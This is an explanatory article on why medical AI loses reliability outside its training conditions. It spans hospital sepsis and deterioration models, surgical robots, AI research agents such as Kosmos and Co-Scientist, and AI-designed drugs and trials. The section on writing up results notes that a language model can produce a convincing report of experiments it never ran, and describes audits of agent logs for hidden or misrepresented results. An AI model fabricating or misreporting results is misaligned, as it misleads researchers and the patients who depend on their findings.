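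These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. A hospital with a slow laboratory therefore gets less protection than the AUROC suggests.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

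### Surgical patients and medical images

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area, tested the new version on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for 9,704 people admitted to hospital after a planned operation. For the same patients and model, the AUROC was 0.91 under the definition of sepsis used for hospital quality reporting, 0.84 under the one the model was trained to predict, and 0.60 under the one used for public health surveillance. A surgeon who hears only that the model has an AUROC of 0.91 for sepsis therefore knows very little about how it will perform on the ward.

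A model's average performance can also stay constant while its performance differs between hospitals. Another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.80, and Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 across outside studies. But among surgical admissions at seven hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

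*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies and found lower performance on outside data in all of them. The largest drop was in a model tested on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity stayed at about 85%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 unaffected patients. The AUROC of a model for prostate scans fell only from 0.95 to 0.91.

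Some surgical software transfers well. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a system, built with data from several hospitals, that outlines instruments and organs during stomach surgery. Its results on outside data closely matched those on the developers' own data. It outlined instruments better than organs, perhaps because mass-produced instruments look alike, while organs vary from patient to patient. But instruments can also be hard to outline, for instance when they cross in the image.

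### Whether greater capability removes the problem

If developers train on enough hospitals, cameras and kinds of operation, fewer cases will be new to the system. Some evidence suggests that this helps. In the radiology review, the accuracy of a model trained at several hospitals fell only from 92.3% to 91.1% when it was used at others. *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026) describes a model that recognises actions such as grasping a needle or pulling back tissue. Researchers tested it on types of operation that were not in its training data, using videos from China and Singapore. It could recognise actions in removals of a lung lobe, but unevenly, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.94 across the ten actions.

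The new Epic model was also more consistent across health systems, with a gap of 0.10 between its best and worst, compared with 0.19 for the old model. Local tuning may account for part of this improvement, but Wong and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the new model itself because every site had tuned the model.

A model can be tested at many hospitals without being tested on a wide range of cases. *Surg-R1* (2026) tests a general-purpose surgical model on six outside datasets, which is more than most developers use. At least four of these datasets consist of gallbladder removals, so they test the model on a familiar operation at new hospitals.

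Rare events are the main obstacle. Reinke and colleagues surveyed 46 surgical AI papers from a leading 2023 conference and found that the median dataset had 37 training videos. A complication that happens in 1 operation out of 200 has a 17% chance of appearing at least once in 37 videos. With 10,000 videos, a developer could expect about 50 examples. Fifty examples might be enough for a simple event, but 50 bleeds from different vessels in patients with different anatomy may have little in common.

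More data of the same kind also can't include instruments that haven't been invented yet. After a concept shift, extra examples of the old technique only reinforce a relationship that no longer holds. A general-purpose model may have learned from textbooks that the cystic artery sometimes crosses the duct, but the patient depends on a different ability, recognising such an artery under blood and inflamed tissue.

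A robot's greater skill in ordinary cases can hide its weakness in rare ones. In an invented example, a robot causes complications in 1% of patients with ordinary anatomy and 30% of those with a rare variant, while the rates for surgeons are 2% and 6%. The robot would have the lower overall complication rate if fewer than 4% of patients had the variant, and the higher rate if more than 4% did.

| Patients with the rare variant | Robot's overall complication rate | Surgeons' overall complication rate |
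|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 2.4% |

A trial at a hospital where 2% of patients have the variant would correctly show superhuman performance. At a referral centre where 10% have it, the same robot would do more harm than the surgeons it replaced. Halving the robot's complication rate in ordinary cases would improve the trial result but would not help patients with the variant.

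### Testing locally

The most direct remedy is for each hospital to test a system on its own patients before relying on it. In a silent test by Dutta and colleagues, the sepsis model scored patients at nine hospitals for more than five months, but clinicians did not see the scores. A silent test can reveal a badly chosen threshold or a group of patients for whom the model works poorly, without putting anyone at risk.

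A local test still covers rare combinations of patient and condition poorly. One test included 198,494 encounters, but only 55 involved planned-surgery patients with sepsis under the quality-reporting definition. Local tests also go out of date as patients, staff and software change.

Testing after the alerts go live can overstate the model's accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the clinical definition of sepsis, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues raise this problem in their 2026 study, but they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely.

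Silent testing works less well for a robot than for a risk score. A hospital could record which movement the robot would have made at each moment while a surgeon operates. But once the robot's choice differs from the surgeon's, the video no longer shows what the robot would have faced next. The test can show that the robot's first step was wrong, but not whether it would have recovered.

### Recalibration

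A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. Recalibration adjusts the scores to make this true at a new hospital. In a pure label shift, it multiplies each patient's odds by a single factor, the odds of the condition at the new hospital divided by the odds at the old one. In the bowel-leak example, the factor is (1/49) ÷ (1/9), or about 0.18, so a patient with a 50% risk at hospital A would have a 16% risk at hospital B.

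Recalibration changes the risk each score represents but not the order in which the scores rank patients, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. It could not have fixed the old Epic model at the hospital where its AUROC was 0.54, because the model barely ranked patients with sepsis above the others. A recalibrated model can also be right on average but wrong for a subgroup, for example if its errors for older and younger patients cancel out.

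Retraining on local records can improve how well a model ranks patients by risk, but the model may learn shortcuts specific to that hospital. Retraining also needs enough local cases, which a small hospital may not have. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery*, a review, recommends that hospitals watch for worsening calibration and recalibrate or retrain when they find it, though by then the model has already given some patients the wrong scores.

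### Stated limits of use

A maker can also state the conditions under which it has shown a system to be safe, which engineers call the operational design domain. For a gallbladder robot, these might cover the type of operation, the camera, the patient's age and the degree of inflammation. A hospital that keeps to these conditions will not use the robot for other operations, such as kidney surgery.

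Hodge and colleagues point out that a system can also fail within its domain. The training data may not cover part of that domain, as with the crossed and branching arteries that SRT-H's developers left out, or the model may have learned something badly despite having plenty of examples. A list of permitted uses does not prevent either kind of failure.

Limits also depend on the quality of the evidence behind them. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of 903 AI devices on the American market. The records reported a clinical study for 505 devices and results by age group for only 117, or 13% of the total. For the rest, a hospital with many elderly patients could not tell from the public record whether to expect a drop in performance like the one in the radiology review.

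Some limits can only be applied once the operation has begun. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives several reasons why software that identifies gallbladder anatomy may fail in a new setting, including inflammation, smoke, blood and partly hidden structures. A surgeon often learns how inflamed a gallbladder is, or where its artery runs, only after the first incisions. The robot may already be operating by then, so someone or something has to notice that the patient is outside the limits.

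## How AI research agents produce false findings

A research agent's mistake can harm many patients, because people may base a trial or a treatment on it before anyone notices, whereas a surgical robot's mistake usually harms one. An agent can go wrong while reading papers, choosing a hypothesis, analysing data, planning an experiment or writing up the result, and a check that catches errors at one stage often misses those at the others.

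Kosmos, made by the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, covers most of this route. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad question, and it works for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse the data while others search the literature, and a shared store of results helps the system choose its next tasks (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. It then writes three or four reports, citing a paper or a piece of code for every statement.

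Kosmos's developers asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or references, and had to reproduce each statement themselves or find support for it in the literature. Mitchener and colleagues give the results as percentages, which are consistent with only one set of statement counts.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
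| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only nineteen interpretations, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, Kosmos did worst on the statements that a doctor or drug company would be most likely to act on.

### Reading the literature

An agent may cite a paper that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the claim. Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but they have to open the paper and find the relevant passage to catch a misreading.

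People also claim more than the evidence supports. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a Stanford University system in which language models play the roles of a lab head, several specialists and a critic who looks for mistakes. The models set up a computer pipeline that redesigned nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to newer variants of the Covid virus. Laboratory tests showed that some of the 92 designs bound to those variants. Mitchener and colleagues write that the project designed nanobodies that "neutralize" the virus. But a nanobody can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells, so the binding tests alone don't show neutralization.

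Access to sources helps prevent false findings. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents, built on Gemini models, that proposes hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that letting the reviewing agent search the web effectively stopped it from inventing hypotheses that looked new but were implausible.

### Choosing a hypothesis

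Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses in a tournament. A language model compares them in pairs, and each win raises a hypothesis's Elo rating, a type of score also used to rank chess players. The ratings kept rising as the system spent more time on a question. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings come from the system's own judgements, not an independent measure of truth. A persuasive but false hypothesis could therefore get a high rating.

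Human experts were much less decisive. They compared answers from Co-Scientist and three other AI models to 11 research questions, ranking them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would have given every model an average of about 2.5. A better check would be to also test some low-ranked hypotheses in the laboratory and see whether they fail more often than the high-ranked ones.

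The quality of the ranking determines how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Their tests detect 80% of real effects (80% power), and 5% of false hypotheses pass by chance (a 5% significance threshold). Eight of the true hypotheses pass, along with about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only 14% of the positive results are correct.

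In general, if π is the share of hypotheses that are true, P is the power and α is the threshold, then the share of positive results that are correct is

π*P* / (π*P* + (1 − π)α)

| Share of tested hypotheses that are true | True findings per 1,000 | False findings per 1,000 | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
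| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |

This is the same problem as the false alarms at the two hospitals with different rates of bowel leaks, except that true hypotheses take the place of sick patients. Ranking hypotheses to raise the share that are true from 1% to 10% would help far more than perfect statistical power, which would raise the share of correct findings only from 14% to 17%.

A stricter threshold also helps. At 0.1% instead of 5%, only one false hypothesis would pass. But if the studies stayed the same size, their power would fall to about 31%, and they would miss 7 of the 10 true effects. Restoring 80% power would require about 2.2 times as many patients or samples in each study.

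### Analysing the data

The 5% in this calculation assumes that the analysis itself is sound. Three common errors let many more false hypotheses through.

Data leakage occurs when a model is built using information from the test data. Suppose an agent searches 20,000 genes for the ones that best separate patients who relapse from those who don't, and only then splits the patients into a training group and a test group. The agent has already used the test patients' data to choose the genes, so the model can score well on those patients even if no gene is related to relapse. Researchers can prevent this by setting the test patients' data aside before the agent sees any data, and letting the agent use it only once.

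Leakage can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Kosmos reproduced three findings that scientists had already made. Two were unpublished or had appeared too late to be in its language models' training data. For the third, the developers say only that Kosmos did not access the paper during the run, so a model could still have learned the result in training.

Another error is to run many analyses and report the best one. If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, an agent that runs ten independent analyses has about a 40% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Ten analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but still more than 5%.

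Robin, a research agent from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, looked for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's data-analysis agent, Finch, can reach different results from the same data and instructions, partly because the analyst has to decide which cell measurements to exclude as debris or dead cells.

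Robin can therefore run ten analyses and look for a consensus. This smooths out random differences, but it can't correct an error that all ten share. For ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that was Robin's best candidate, Finch calculated that treated cells took in 7.5 times as much material as untreated ones. A human analysis gave 1.75 times. Both analyses found an effect, but the increase was 650% in the first and 75% in the second. Writing an analysis plan before the experiment and then having a person analyze the raw data separately would reveal such a gap.

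An agent may also mistake confounding for cause. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. If surgeons give a new drug mainly to fitter patients, patients who get it will do better than those who don't, even if the drug has no effect. Kosmos found statistical evidence that high levels of SOD2, a protein in the blood, "may causally reduce" scarring of the heart. The surest check is an experiment that changes only the level of the protein.

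An experiment that Kosmos re-analysed shows how this works. Researchers had switched on certain brain cells in mice, which cooled the animals' bodies and protected their brains from injury. Either the cells or the cold could have provided the protection, so the researchers kept some of the mice warm while the cells were active. Those mice got no benefit, so the cold was evidently necessary. Kosmos could use this comparison only because people had thought to include the warm mice.

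### From the computer to the laboratory

An experiment can go to plan and still be unable to answer the question. In the mouse data, Kosmos found signs, as the original researchers had, that cooled brains were recycling some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out that the brains were making these molecules from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this, because they recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. A specialist who reads the plan and asks what each possible result would show can catch this error before anyone spends money on the experiment.

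None of the four systems did its own laboratory work.

| System | What people confirmed | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 3 of the first 5 drugs, and 1 of 3 drugs new to the disease, inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish | The developers and collaborating scientists |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | Drugs against 2 of 3 proposed targets reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue | Collaborating scientists |
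| Robin | Ripasudil increased the uptake of tiny beads by retinal cells | FutureHouse's researchers |
| Virtual Lab | Some nanobodies bound to newer Covid variants | Human researchers |
| Kosmos | Separate analyses supported its seven findings | An expert in each field |

Oncologists picked the drugs from Co-Scientist's top candidates, so the success rates measure the system and the oncologists together. The rates look high, but most of the system's ideas might still be wrong. A comparison with drugs that oncologists chose without Co-Scientist would help separate the system's contribution from theirs.

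The result for KIRA6, the successful new drug, also depends on which cells are examined. Scientists compare such drugs by the concentration that halves cell growth or survival, so a lower concentration means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 nM |

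Gottweis and colleagues report all five values but emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6. KIRA6 was weaker in two of the four leukaemia lines than in TK6, the cells it should spare. The researchers suggest that the drug may work best on leukaemia cells that resemble stem cells. This new hypothesis is reasonable, but it was drawn from the same results, so it needs to be tested on new cells.

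Another of the drugs, binimetinib, was very potent against most of the leukaemia cells, but it had already shown limited benefit in a trial in patients with advanced leukaemia. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in treatment, which the dish experiments can't test. Robin's result has a similar limit, because it doesn't show whether the drug saves anyone's sight. Robin's developers used beads because they were available. Robin had suggested fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but those wouldn't have shown this either.

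Both papers appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Robin's developers, quoted by Nature Asia, caution that such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. According to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Robin study adds tests in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. These tests make the effect on cells more credible, but peer reviewers don't normally repeat experiments, so a test by an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence.

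### Writing up the results

The worst error at this stage is to report results that nobody obtained. A language model can write a convincing account, with plausible numbers, of an experiment it never ran. To catch this, someone has to rerun the code from the raw data and check every number in the paper against the output and the logs.

*The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven AI scientist systems and marks three as fully automating paper writing. All three work in computer science, so the best evidence about this stage comes from that field. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models for tabular data.

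The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering, including reviewing literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing computers. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer prose. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' two papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

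Kirgis and colleagues searched the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when later tests contradicted them. Their main weakness was judgement. They had reasonable ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but gave up on them after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six signals for detecting distribution shift, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal inside the model would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

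An AI research agent can also produce a false negative, by reporting that there is no effect when its experiment missed a real one. Calculations of false positives don't count these errors. A test with 30% power misses a real effect 70% of the time, and a paper that presents such a miss as a finding of no effect can discourage other researchers from pursuing a good idea. Before an agent reports that there was no effect, it should have to state how large an effect its experiment could have detected.

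Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when it was tested on one of the questions, so the problem was not limited to one model. Both models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones. It is less certain that the results carry over to medical research, where researchers often have to wait weeks for cells or patients before learning that an idea was wrong.

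Low statistical power also limits what is known about whether chatbots could help untrained people do harmful biological laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Half could use leading language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant. But the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the language models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as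 an estimate of the worst-case risk, and it is weak evidence about the stronger models released since.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

A correct finding is not a discovery if somebody else made it first. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had made a discovery in biology with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. The agents had searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20.

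An agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one enzyme. The row resembled the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's laboratory then found that the row produces a series of short RNAs. The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that the repeats and an additional protein are new, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

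Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in that research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with Claude.

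If the two groups found the repeats independently, the match makes it more likely that the pattern is real, although Anthropic's agents may not have been the first to notice it. If the Copenhagen group's work reached the agents, for example through Claude's training data, the match adds no support, and the discovery would be a case of leakage. Anthropic's training records and the agents' logs could show which happened, but a literature search can't, because the earlier work was unpublished.

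The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected a possible new gene-editing mechanism, and Goel's headline called it a "gene-editing system". Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

### The load on replication

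Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study with new data, catches errors that every earlier check missed. It is effective at filtering out false findings that arose by chance. If another team repeated the 58 positive results from the 1,000 hypotheses, with the same power and threshold, about 6 true findings and 2 or 3 false ones would be positive again. The share of positive results that are true would rise from 14% to 72%.

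Generating hypotheses faster makes it harder to repeat every positive result. A field that tested 10,000 hypotheses a year instead of 1,000 would have about 580 positive results to repeat. If its laboratories could still repeat only 58, nine out of ten would go unchecked. The extra hypotheses may also be less likely to be true, because researchers tend to test their best ideas first. If 1% of hypotheses are true, laboratories have to repeat about 7 positive results for each true one among them, and if 0.1% are true, they have to repeat about 63.

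Kosmos can produce findings much faster than a person can check them. Its developers estimate that one run does as much work as an expert could do in 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. One person would need roughly that long to check the whole run by redoing it. Most users would check only the statements that matter to them, which is sensible if the error is in one of those statements, but could miss an error in an earlier step that they all depend on.

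AI reviewers could take over some of the checking. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts later raised. The research agents mostly responded by adding caveats, even when the criticism called for a new design. Their own reviewing agent never recommended accepting a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the research agents gave its opinion too much weight. Since both final papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

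## From AI-proposed treatment to clinical trial

Scientists have tested the proposals from Robin and Co-Scientist only on cells and lab-grown tissue. A drug based on such a proposal still has to go through laboratory tests, animal studies, ethics review and three phases of trials in people before a company can sell it. AI can shorten parts of this process, but each check catches errors that the others miss.

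### What each check catches

| Check | Error it can catch | What is lost if AI replaces or shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | The drug misses its target or kills healthy cells | Evidence from outside the model that proposed the drug |
| Animal studies | Harm that appears only when organs interact | Warning of harms that nobody thought to model |
| Ethics review | Risks out of proportion to the likely benefit, or poorly informed participants | A judgement by people with no stake in the study |
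| Phase 1, 20–100 people | Unsafe doses and common side effects | The first evidence of how the human body handles the drug |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | A tolerable drug that doesn't seem to work | An early test of the idea behind the drug |
| Phase 3, 300–3,000 patients | A drug that is no better than the alternative, or has less common harms | Reliable evidence on outcomes that matter to patients |
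| Independent safety monitoring | Harm that builds up during a trial | The chance to stop before more people come to harm |

The trial sizes are FDA figures, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. About 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3.

An AI prediction does little harm when a company adds it before one of these checks, for example to discard molecules that look toxic before anyone makes them. Replacing the check with the prediction is riskier, because the model that designs a drug and the model that predicts its toxicity may have the same blind spot if developers trained both on the same data.

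Smaller trials also miss more side effects. A side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people who take the drug, but only a 26% chance among 300. A company that used favourable simulations to justify the smaller trial would probably not see that side effect before the drug went on sale.

On 21 September 2026, the FDA issued a rule clarifying that companies can use computer models, human cells and other non-animal methods as safety evidence before the first trial in people (FDA, 2026). The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. It takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless significant objections lead the FDA to withdraw it (National Law Review, *Beyond Animal Testing*, 2026).

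The FDA accepts that animal studies may remain important where harm arises from interactions among several organ systems. A liver-cell model might show that a drug is safe for the liver, but not how the drug affects the heart after the liver has metabolized it.

In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board has to approve a drug trial before anyone enrols. It weighs the risks against the likely benefits and checks what participants will be told. AI-designed studies go through the same review, but a language model can produce a well-written protocol based on weak evidence. A board could reasonably ask which parts of the design came from an AI system, who checked them, and which laboratory or animal results support the starting dose. If a model will determine part of participants' care, the consent form should explain that.

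During a large trial, an independent committee can compare the treatment groups while doctors and patients still don't know who is getting the drug. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes two cancer trials in which FDA scientists can follow results as they emerge. Faster data could help stop a harmful drug sooner, but repeated analysis raises the risk of a false positive. For a useless drug tested five times at the 5% threshold, that risk is about 14%. Committees therefore need stricter thresholds for early results, set in advance.

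### How AI-designed drugs have performed

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. It took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate for preclinical development. The drug then went through animal studies and a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people.

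The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned patients to take a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug. Rare problems included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

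The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. This is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity.

But each group had only about 18 patients, so a 500 mL error in one patient's reading would shift the group's average by about 28 mL. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, calls the result promising but says it needs confirmation in larger groups. A second phase 2a trial, planned for 60 patients in the United States, is the same length and uses similar doses, so it can test whether the result holds elsewhere but not whether the drug prolongs life.

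Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug did not get beyond an early-stage trial.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. According to AIAIAI.FYI, there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered", so any count of such drugs in late-stage trials depends on the definition used.

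Success rates are also hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a phase 2 advancement rate of 45% for biotech companies built around AI, compared with 29% across the industry, but describes the data as limited. If the 45% came from 20 drugs, for example, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 65%. Advancing a drug is also partly a business decision, and a small company with only one drug has a strong reason to continue.

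AI-discovered drugs also tend to do better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau cautions that this advantage may not last. That would make sense if AI is better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at finding the cause of a disease.

### When a better measurement means a worse outcome

Lung capacity in the rentosertib trial is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of an outcome such as symptoms or survival. Surrogates save time because a trial that measures survival can take years. They are reliable only if a drug that improves the measurement also improves the outcome.

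The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which involved no AI, is the classic example of a surrogate that failed. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomised those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so everyone in the main comparison had already responded well on the surrogate.

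| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

These results, published in 1991, cover an average of ten months of follow-up. The trial's safety board had recommended stopping the two drugs in 1989, when it became clear that more patients were dying on them. The extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely.

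A more powerful optimiser makes the choice of endpoint matter more, because it can find drugs that push the measurement further. Suppose that a drug improves a surrogate by *x* units, and that its effect on health is

*x* − 0.2*x*²

The first term is the benefit of the change, and the second is harm from the same mechanism, which grows faster.

| Improvement in the surrogate | Effect on health |
|---|---|
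| 1 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +1.2 |
| 4 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.2 |

A chemist who could test only a few molecules might stop at one that scores 2 on a laboratory test and is a useful drug. An AI system that searched millions might find one that scores 6 but harms patients. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the score leaves out the harm.

Even without such harm, testing more candidates can make the best one look better than it is. The top score among 1,000 candidates is likely to owe more to chance than the top score among 10, so the winner is more likely to fall short of that score in the next test.

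In September 2026, Novartis reported that pelacarsen did not reduce major heart attacks or strokes in a trial. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen company that simulates trials with AI, had predicted the trial would succeed. Its model may have given too much weight to lipoprotein(a), but the prediction could have been wrong for another reason.

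The company had shared predictions for several trials with Reuters before the results were known, and five of the first six were right. Recording predictions in advance is a fair way to test a forecaster, but someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time.

A measurement is a better check on an AI-proposed treatment if the AI system did not optimise for it. Insilico's system designed rentosertib to block TNIK, so a laboratory test of whether the drug blocks TNIK would mostly confirm that the design had worked. Patients' lung capacity gives more independent evidence, and survival would give better evidence still.

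### Using AI to design the trial

Drug companies also use AI in the trials themselves. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the FDA's draft guidance on AI, said its uses include selecting patients, predicting their outcomes and creating "digital twins", according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A digital twin here is a simulated version of a participant that researchers can use to estimate what would have happened without the drug.

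Selecting participants with a high predicted risk can make a trial much smaller. If researchers need 300 heart attacks to compare two treatments, they need about 6,000 people with a 5% risk or 3,000 people with a 10% risk. Random assignment within the high-risk group still gives a fair comparison, but the result may not apply to people at lower risk. Suppose the drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks and causes a serious bleed in 1.5% of patients. For every 1,000 patients treated, it would cause 15 serious bleeds in either group, but it would prevent 20 heart attacks in the 10% risk group and only 10 in the 5% risk group.

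Researchers can use predicted outcomes safely as a covariate, a piece of information about each participant that they take into account in the analysis. Let *Y* be a participant's outcome and *M* the outcome that a model predicted before treatment began. The adjusted estimate of the drug's effect is

(average *Y* on drug − average *Y* on placebo) − *b* × (average *M* on drug − average *M* on placebo)

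Here *b* is a number that sets the size of the adjustment. If the drug group happened to include fitter patients, the model would predict better outcomes for that group, and the second part would correct for that. Because patients were assigned to the drug at random, the average predictions in the two groups differ only by chance. The adjustment therefore averages zero over many possible trials, even if the model is badly wrong.

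A good model makes the estimate more precise. If the correlation between prediction and outcome is *r*, adjustment multiplies the variance by about 1 − *r*². A trial therefore needs about 25% fewer participants if the correlation is 0.5, and the same number as before if the model is useless.

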